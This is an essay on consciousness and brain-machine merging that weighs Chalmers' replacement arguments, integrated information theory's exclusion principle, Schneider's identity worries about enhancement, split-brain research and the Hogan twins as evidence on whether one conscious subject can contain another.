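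The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who notices that she is going blind as chips replace her neurons. She wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her head could produce this new thought, because her remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. This reply seems right. If the replacements are exact, Ruth won't be trapped inside her head, unable to control what she says.

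Another objection is that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some blind patients with brain damage deny that they are blind. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

His dancing-qualia argument concerns chips that change experience without removing it. Suppose Ruth sees red where her silicon version would see blue. Then two brains in the series that differ by at most a tenth of their parts must have noticeably different experiences. A surgeon installs the silicon version of that tenth in the first brain as a backup circuit, with a switch. When the surgeon flips the switch back and forth, the patient's experience of an apple switches between the two colours. The patient is paying full attention but notices nothing, because the two circuits do the same job. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

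### IIT's answer to the argument

IIT's defenders reject organisational invariance. They think two systems can work in the same way and still differ in consciousness, as Findlay and colleagues concluded about their 117-unit computer and the system it simulated.

Under IIT, whether Ruth remains conscious depends on the physical circuits in the replacements. If the chips had the same connections as her neurons and affected one another in the same ways, her φ might hardly change, and she would remain conscious. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) considers the opposite case. Tiny devices in the brain send each neuron's inputs to an external digital computer, which works out the response and sends it back. As the computer takes over more neurons, it also takes over the connections between them. Such hardware has low φ, so Shanahan takes IIT to imply that consciousness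 gradually fades while behaviour stays the same.

Under the current version of the theory, the loss might be less smooth. Replaced neurons would drop out of the conscious system, and as it shrank, Ruth might lose colours one month and melodies another. The system could also break up. Suppose it has a φ of 5, and each half would have a φ of 3 by itself. (This ignores the division by possible connections.) The surgeon first replaces the neurons that link the halves. The computer still passes their signals along, but a route through hardware outside the system doesn't count as a connection within it. The whole system's φ, which here is the loss from separating the halves, therefore falls. Once it is below 3, each half has more φ than the whole, and one subject becomes two. Further replacement breaks both halves into fragments with almost no experience, though Ruth goes on chatting to her friends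 throughout.

This gives IIT's defenders an answer to step 4. Chalmers argues that gradual dependencies can never add up to a sudden jump. But a rule that selects the system with the most φ can turn a gradual change into a sudden one, as it did when the composite's φ exceeded that of Ruth's cortex. Chalmers could still object that such a rule is an implausible law of nature.

People who doubt that the all-silicon version is conscious can also answer the argument about Joe. They already think that its organisation can produce false reports of bright red. Joe has the same organisation, and it is hard to see why having some experience left should make his reports reliable. Chalmers does point out that in the all-silicon case, unlike Joe's, there is nobody to be mistaken. Still, his argument has little force against people who already distrust such reports. They have to accept that Joe is possible,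 but that adds little to what they accepted at the start.

Shanahan tries to show how hard this is to accept by imagining that Tononi himself undergoes the procedure without knowing it. The resulting digital twin still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. Shanahan expects that when researchers show the twin what is inside his head, he will give up his view of computers before his claim to be conscious. The procedure is also reversible, so Tononi could earn $10,000 by letting someone torture the twin, with the memory erased before his own neurons start working again. If IIT is right, nobody would feel any pain, but Shanahan bets that no supporter of the theory would accept the offer.

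Refusing would be sensible for anyone less than certain of IIT, so the bet is little evidence for or against the theory. A better objection is that Tononi's φ plays no part in causing him to say that he is conscious. The causes of his statement match those of his twin's step for step, so it is unclear why his should count as knowledge and the twin's as a mistake. Supporters of IIT have to say that people know about their experience by having it, whatever causes their reports.

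*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) raises the related problem that, if unconscious equivalents of us could do everything we do, it is hard to explain what experience is for and why it evolved. Defenders of integrated information theory (IIT) answer that an integrated brain can fit more functions into a limited number of neurons, so evolution could favour integration because it saves space and energy.

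If IIT is right about the external computer, Ruth stops existing as a conscious subject because too little integration is left in her head, not because a larger conscious system absorbs her. So even someone who thinks that conscious systems can overlap could accept this result.

Schneider hopes that experiments could reveal which chips are safe. In her "chip test", as Turner and Schneider describe it, surgeons replace tissue involved in consciousness with a chip and see whether the patient reports that something is missing. The test could detect a chip that works badly, but not one that copies the tissue's function perfectly without supporting experience, because the patient's reports would be the same either way. Chalmers says there is no point in trying his own switch, since we already know that the patient will report no change.

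### Schneider's argument that enhancement could kill unnoticed

In the Nautilus excerpt, Schneider warns that people who enhance their brains may end their lives without knowing it. This could happen if the chips cannot support consciousness, but she thinks the danger remains even if they can. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) imagines someone who gets a chip to improve her working memory, another years later to connect her to the internet, and then one enhancement after another. Schneider asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

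Her reasoning starts from *essential properties*, the features a person must keep to go on existing. Philosophers disagree about what these are. If the brain's living tissue is essential, chips that replace too much of it will end the person. If the person's psychology is essential, a drastic change in memory or personality could do the same. The being that remained might be conscious, remember the person's childhood and believe that it was the same person, so nobody would notice that the original person no longer existed.

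This argument rests entirely on personal identity. It does not require a second system that overlaps the person's brain or a rule about which of two systems is conscious, so it would apply equally to a drug that gave someone a new character overnight. The two dangers can also occur separately. Ruth's link could change her so much that, on the psychological view, she no longer exists, even if it stayed far below the threshold at which the composite excludes her cortex. Or the composite could exclude her cortex while her memories and character continued undisturbed, in which case the psychological view implies that she survives as the composite.

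The argument shows that enhancement is risky given what we don't know, not that it kills. Small additions seem safe on each of the accounts considered above, as long as they change a person's psychology gradually. Given the disagreement over identity, Turner and Schneider want regulators to require buyers of brain enhancements to learn about the debate, much as patients considering genetic tests first meet a counsellor. They also advise people to choose devices that work alongside healthy brain tissue over devices that replace it, but warn that a radical enough addition might still end a person, depending on what is essential to her.

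## Evidence from divided and joined brains

Nobody has merged a human brain with an AI system, but surgeons have cut the main link between the two halves of some people's brains, and one pair of living twins was born with connected brains. About a tenth of the usual connection seems enough to keep two hemispheres working together, and two people can apparently feel each other's sensations without becoming one person. It is much harder to learn from these cases whether one conscious subject can exist inside another, which premise 2 denies.

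### The classic split-brain experiments

The corpus callosum is a thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the left and right hemispheres. Since the 1940s, surgeons have sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures spreading from one side to the other. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga worked out how to question each hemisphere of these patients separately (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*).

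Split-brain experiments rely on the brain's crossed wiring. The right hemisphere receives whatever appears to the left of where a person is looking, and it controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives whatever appears to the right, and it controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. If an experimenter briefly shows a picture of a key on the left, the patient says he saw nothing, but his left hand can pick out a key from a tray. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two words. When "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right, the patient says he saw "dog", while his left hand draws a fire. He never reports a hot dog, although each hemisphere has read its own word correctly.

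Koch concludes in *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* that these patients have "two conscious minds in one skull". Tononi took the same view in 2004.

Yet split-brain patients behave normally in everyday life and say they feel unchanged, as de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain*. If Koch is right, the operation put a second subject in each patient's head, and the subject who could speak reported no change. This is another reason not to rely on Ruth's assurance that she feels like herself.

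The experiments also allow other interpretations. In one, researchers flashed a digit on the left to a patient known as Joe. He guessed the digit aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he said the right number. De Haan and colleagues note that this could be two agents communicating with each other, or one agent who knows the answer and has trouble saying it.

### One perceiver or two

Yair Pinto, Edward de Haan and their colleagues reopened the question by studying two patients with completely severed callosums. As in the classic experiments, the patients could not compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. But they could report the presence and location of a stimulus anywhere in the visual field. They also identified stimuli much better than chance, whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. According to de Haan's summary in the Cognitive Neuroscience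 Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), how they responded made no difference even when they were confident of their answers, which makes it less likely that they were guessing from unconscious information.

In the 2017 study, one patient matched pictures to each other better on the left side and pictures to words better on the right, so his two hemispheres evidently still had different strengths. But he did better with pictures on the left even when he answered aloud or with his right hand, which shouldn't happen if only a mute right hemisphere had seen them. The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) presented the work as strong evidence against two independent perceivers. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) again argued that automatic processes are split in these patients while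 conscious ones remain unified.

There are other ways to explain the results. Surgeons leave many deeper pathways between the hemispheres intact, and information may cross through those. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. Or the hemispheres may have learned to cue each other, for example through a slight eye movement that reveals where the stimulus was. All three explanations are compatible with two subjects who have become good at cooperating. De Haan and 11 colleagues, a group that includes people on both sides of the dispute, concluded in 2020 that the evidence was insufficient to settle it.

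Michael Miller's group has since given a computerised version of Pinto's task to newly studied patients in Germany and found no sign of unified control. The group tracked the patients' eyes, because a stray glance can show a stimulus to the wrong hemisphere. However, these were not Pinto's patients, and split-brain patients vary in their language abilities and in which pathways remain.

If Pinto is right, both IIT and global workspace theory face a problem, since de Haan and colleagues take both to imply that hemispheres with little communication would be separate conscious agents. They say recurrent processing theory, by contrast, allows information to belong to one mind without being integrated. Pinto's view would not entirely reassure Ruth, because if a few deep pathways can keep two hemispheres within one subject, a fairly weak link might also be enough to join her brain and a device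 into one subject.

### A patient with one centimetre left

The German group includes BT, whose surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. About a centimetre remained at the very back, in the splenium. Bekir and colleagues tested him about six years later, alongside three patients with complete cuts. They expected him to combine visual information from the two sides but to fail at everything else.

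The table gives correct answers out of the number of attempts. In each pair of tasks, a patient can do the first with one hemisphere but needs both for the second.

| Task | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel a touch on one hand and show its place with the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Feel a touch on one hand and show its place with the other | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
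| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | Not tested |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | Not tested |

BT showed no disconnection on any task. TJ insisted that she felt nothing when the researchers put an object in her left hand, so they stopped after one attempt. Yet when they touched that hand, she could use the same hand to show them exactly where.

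Some of these scores are weak evidence because there were so few attempts. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, when guessing would have got about one right. The researchers still classed this as a failure because it fell just short of statistical significance. TJ's scores of 26 out of 26 with one hand and 4 out of 30 across hands are much stronger evidence.

Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned the brains of a slightly larger group. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that four patients had complete cuts, a fifth had about 62% of the callosum left, and BT had about 10%. The researchers recorded brain activity while the patients rested and compared it with scans of 100 healthy adults. In the four patients with complete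 cuts, activity in one hemisphere rose and fell largely independently of activity in the other. In BT and the other patient with a partial cut, the hemispheres were about as synchronised as in healthy people.

BT's brain had probably reorganised itself. Miller told Fernandez that his team had found signs of "unusual routing", with some networks running from the front of the brain to the back, where they may have crossed the remaining fibres. Bekir and colleagues also cite earlier patients with only the splenium left who failed some tasks within months of surgery. But nobody tested BT before his operation or soon after it, so he might never have had a disconnection to recover from. A later study listed by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society partly addresses this problem by including electrical recordings from two other patients before and after surgery.

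The scans show which areas are active together, but this doesn't establish that the areas are coupled. Two clocks set by the same radio signal show the same time without affecting each other. BT's test results show that information crosses between his hemispheres, but neither the tests nor the scans give a value of φ.

### Whether the mind divides at a sharp point

At a symposium in March 2026, Koch presented BT's case as support for IIT's prediction that one mind would suddenly become two as the connection between the hemispheres weakened. Koch said BT still has a single mind, while patients with complete cuts have two. He added that BT's remaining fibres connect the back of the cortex, where IIT's defenders locate the conscious system.

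The results fit this account, but they would also fit a gradual division. BT had about 10% of his callosum left and the patients with complete cuts had none, so the scans don't show what happens in between. Some earlier patients failed only some tasks, which suggests that function, at least, can break down piece by piece. Bekir and colleagues consider a threshold below which too few fibres remain for the brain to reorganise and recover its abilities, but the number of subjects need not change at that threshold.

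Global workspace theory can explain the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues note that each hemisphere has its own prefrontal hub, so a complete cut could leave two workspaces. If BT's remaining fibres carry the broadcast between hemispheres, he has one workspace. To support IIT's emphasis on the back of the cortex, researchers would need to compare BT with someone who had only a small strip of fibres left at the front. Miller lists this comparison among the open questions.

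None of this evidence tests exclusion. Suppose a complete cut does leave two subjects. According to IIT, neither hemisphere was a subject before the operation, because the whole cortex excluded both. If conscious systems can overlap, each hemisphere may have been a subject all along, inside a larger one that the operation ended. The patient would behave the same way on either account, both before and after the operation.

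The theories can also disagree about how many subjects there are after a split. Tononi's 2004 version of IIT, unlike the current one, allowed a third, much less conscious subject that contained both hemispheres and a shared source of input below the cortex. No split-brain experiment has looked for this third subject, and since it would share its neurons with the other two, it is hard to see what behaviour could reveal it.

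### What the Hogan twins share

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. A thin band of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, a deep structure that relays signals from every sense except smell. *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects reports about them from their family, journalists and documentary makers.

With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can describe what Krista's eyes see, and Krista can do the same for one of Tatiana's eyes. Each can tell where someone is touching the other, and each can move some of the other's limbs. Krista dislikes ketchup and tries to stop Tatiana from eating it, apparently because she tastes it too. Their mother says she has never seen one of them happy without the other. The twins also say they talk to each other in their heads.

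But they have different tastes and personalities, and they argue. One can sleep while the other is awake. They use "I" and "we" much as other people do, with occasional slips. They don't always experience pain the same way, either. When Tatiana hurt herself in a sledging accident, Krista said she had felt it but that it hadn't hurt her, although both cried.

When Cochrane wrote, no scientist had published a thorough first-hand study of the twins. Documentaries tend to include the most striking moments, and nobody had properly tested even simple claims. Cochrane suggests a test in which the twins silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment. Success would be good evidence of a private channel between them but would not show that they shared any experiences.

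### One shared pain or two similar ones

When both twins feel a touch on Krista's cheek, they may share a single experience, which would be a partial overlap, or they may have two similar experiences, one in each brain. If the experiences are separate, signals from the cheek could divide at the thalamus and become conscious separately on each side, or Krista's experience could cause a copy in Tatiana. Cochrane admits that neither the twins' reports nor ordinary brain scans can settle this. Even if their descriptions matched perfectly, Tatiana might have a very accurate copy of Krista's experience rather than a share in it.

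He nevertheless argues that they probably share some experiences, and his best case is pain:

1. The brain has no single place where everything becomes conscious.
2. Each detail of an experience, such as a colour, generally depends on the place that processes that detail, and the brain does not keep making new copies of it elsewhere.
3. Some of the processing of pain happens in the thalamus or before it.
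4. When Krista hurts her arm, Tatiana gets the information by drawing on that processing in Krista's brain.
5. So at least part of the pain is a single experience that both twins have.

Basile's point that context changes how an experience feels could also be an objection here. Cochrane answers this kind of objection with the example of a musical chord. If both twins hear the same D, but one hears it with an F sharp and the other with an F natural, the chords sound different, yet the D contributes the same thing to each.

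The argument is weakest where it infers experience from processing. The retina also processes visual details, but under IIT it only supplies the conscious system with input. The early stages of pain processing might likewise only supply input to each twin's conscious system. Cochrane replies that whatever makes a detail conscious can do so without copying it, even if it involves the whole brain. But under IIT an experience is the causal structure of an entire complex, and under a strict version of global workspace theory it consists in the broadcast. The twins have separate workspaces, and Cochrane grants that the strict version would rule out shared experiences.

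If he is right, the twins are a counterexample to any exclusion principle that forbids partial overlap, including IIT's. An anti-nesting principle, which says that a conscious whole cannot have conscious parts, would survive because neither twin is part of the other. It would still apply to Ruth, whose brain lies wholly inside the composite, but it would be much harder to defend if two subjects had been shown to share some of their neurons.

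A third possibility is that there is no exact number of subjects. Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, argues that a split-brain patient's experiences may be only partly unified, and that it can be useful to count one mind for some purposes and two for others. This fits the twins' behaviour well, since they act as two people when they argue and almost as one when they have a headache. But it may not satisfy someone who wants to know whether Ruth is still having experiences.

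### Koch's reply about the twins

When Koch imagined joining his brain to Michael Egnor's in the 2025 debate, Egnor replied that the experiment had already occurred naturally in the Hogan twins. According to the transcript in Mind Matters, he said that the twins share sensations and emotions but have different personalities and, as far as he knew, separate intellects. He thought this fit his view that the intellect is immaterial.

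Koch replied that the twins have two independent sets of cortical hemispheres and are joined only at the thalamus, so they are separate. He said that if their prefrontal areas were joined, they would have a single intellect. He also said that they fall asleep at the same time and wondered whether they have the same dreams. However, one twin can reportedly sleep while the other is awake.

This is a good answer to Egnor, because separate cortices would explain separate intellects without anything immaterial. IIT should also lead us to expect this, because a thin band between two deep relay stations looks like an easy place to divide the combined system. The remark about prefrontal areas is harder to reconcile with IIT, whose defenders place most of the conscious system at the back of the cortex. Joining the prefrontal areas might let the twins reason together without making them one subject.

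The twins are neither a counterexample to Koch's prediction nor confirmation of it, because nobody has measured how strongly their brains are coupled. They do suggest that a link between brains can carry sights, tastes and some control of another body and still leave two people. If Ruth's device gave her equally vivid access to what it was doing, that alone would not be a sign that she had merged with it. The comparison is limited because the twins' brains developed with their connection, while Ruth would receive hers as an adult.

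### Fibres and electrodes

Koch estimates that the corpus callosum has about 200 million fibres, and Miller estimates about 250 million. If the fibres were evenly spread, BT would have 20 to 25 million left. Noland Arbaugh's Neuralink implant has 1,024 electrodes, and Casey Harrell's speech implant has 256.

| Connection | Approximate size | What people with it are like |
|---|---|---|
| Intact corpus callosum | 200–250 million fibres | One person, with no disconnection |
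| BT's remaining strip | 20–25 million fibres, if evenly spread | One person, with no disconnection on the tests |
| Completely cut callosum | No callosal fibres, but deeper pathways remain | Disconnection on many tasks; one or two subjects |
| The Hogan twins' thalamic bridge | Unknown | Two people who appear to share sensations |
| Arbaugh's Neuralink implant | 1,024 electrodes, which only record | One person controlling a cursor |

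An intact callosum has about 200,000 fibres for every electrode in Arbaugh's implant, and BT's strip has about 20,000 for every electrode. The number of electrodes would have to double about 14 times to match the number of fibres in BT's strip. This suggests that nobody with a current implant is close to merging with a machine.

Engineers can't use it to decide where to stop, though, because electrodes aren't equivalent to fibres. One electrode can record from several neurons, and one fibre can branch and contact many cells. The type of connection also matters more than the number. Under IIT, if a million electrodes only recorded, the composite would still have a φ of zero.

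BT's strip also doesn't establish the smallest connection that would work, since half of it, or even a tenth, might have been enough. People born without a corpus callosum often show no disconnection, as Bekir and colleagues note, probably because their brains develop other routes. But BT's hemispheres had worked together for 22 years before his surgery, and then had six years to adapt to a smaller connection. Two systems that had never worked together might need far more fibres to become equally integrated, or might never become so.

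Even an exact minimum for BT would not apply to Ruth, because under IIT the minimum depends on which systems are linked and where.

### What experiments on the theories have tested

In *Is IIT empirically testable, and what does it say about the metaphysics*, Mørch separates IIT's claims about what ultimately exists from its claim that consciousness goes with a maximum of integrated information (φ). She thinks experiments could in principle test the second claim. But researchers need signs of consciousness that don't depend on the theory, and φ is very hard to measure. Theories also differ on whether someone can have an experience without being able to use or report it, so researchers who hold different theories may interpret the same result differently.

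The best-known test so far was an adversarial experiment, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on what each theory predicts. The Cogitate Consortium published it in *Nature* in 2025. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images, such as faces and letters, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head, or electrodes already implanted in patients' brains for medical reasons.

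IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would keep representing an image for as long as it was visible and stay synchronised with one another. The researchers found the lasting activity but not the lasting synchrony. Global workspace theory predicted that prefrontal areas would represent what people saw, with a burst of activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Prefrontal areas carried some of the information, but not all the details the theory predicted, and the second burst was mostly missing.

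The missing synchrony counts against IIT's account of where and how the brain supports an experience, but it has little bearing on the exclusion principle. Every participant had one ordinary brain, and the researchers assumed one subject in each. They didn't change how strongly two candidate systems were coupled, or look for a smaller subject inside a larger one. A defender of IIT who dropped the exclusion principle could have made the same predictions about the images.

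### Linking brains on purpose

The real experiments closest to Koch's proposed bridge between two brains only send simple messages from one brain to another, which is far from a merger. Zohny and Savulescu describe BrainNet, a 2019 system in which three people played a game like Tetris. Two of them could see the screen, and electrodes on their scalps picked up their decisions about whether to rotate a block. The third could not see the screen and received the decisions through magnetic pulses to the visual part of the brain.

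Zohny and Savulescu also recall an old suggestion by the philosopher Paul Churchland. Neurons would grow connections to an implant that turns brain activity into microwaves, so that two people could coordinate as closely as two hemispheres do. Such a link would let researchers strengthen the connection between the two brains gradually. If IIT is correct, they should find two subjects when the connection is weak and one when it passes some threshold. Cochrane's view suggests instead that the two people would share more and more experiences until they shared them all.

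The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed connecting one hemisphere of a person's brain to an artificial hemisphere. Surgeons would cut the corpus callosum and place dense electrode arrays at the cut, so that a machine could exchange signals with one hemisphere much as the other used to. By itself, that hemisphere would see only half of the visual field. If the person then saw both halves as a single scene, Watanabe argues, the machine must be contributing conscious vision of its own.

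However, the person's remaining hemisphere might be producing the whole experience from the signals it received. In Pinto's patients, information about the left side of the visual field seems to reach speech without a callosum, so a spoken report of something there wouldn't prove that the machine was conscious. Watanabe's design is meant to prevent this by limiting the machine to the kind of signals that normally cross between hemispheres, but it is hard to know how much experience a hemisphere can produce from those signals.

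Suppose his test succeeds, and the person says, "I can see everything again, and I'm still me." Like Ruth's testimony, this statement would not show whether the earlier subject had survived or a composite had replaced it. Koch's experiment has the same problem. Disconnecting him and Egnor afterwards would not solve it, because their memories of being connected could be the same either way.

De Haan and colleagues suggest a way to count agents without relying on speech. They would ask a split-brain patient to choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining something particular. They would then use a brain scanner to read the answer from each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres often chose differently, that would be strong evidence of two agents. Researchers could run the same test on Ruth's cortex and her device, and frequent disagreement would suggest that the two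 had not merged.

They would learn much less from agreement. If Ruth were still a subject inside the composite, she and the composite would share the neurons that made the choice, so they would always choose alike. The scanner would show the same result if the composite had excluded her, because those neurons would still make the same choice.
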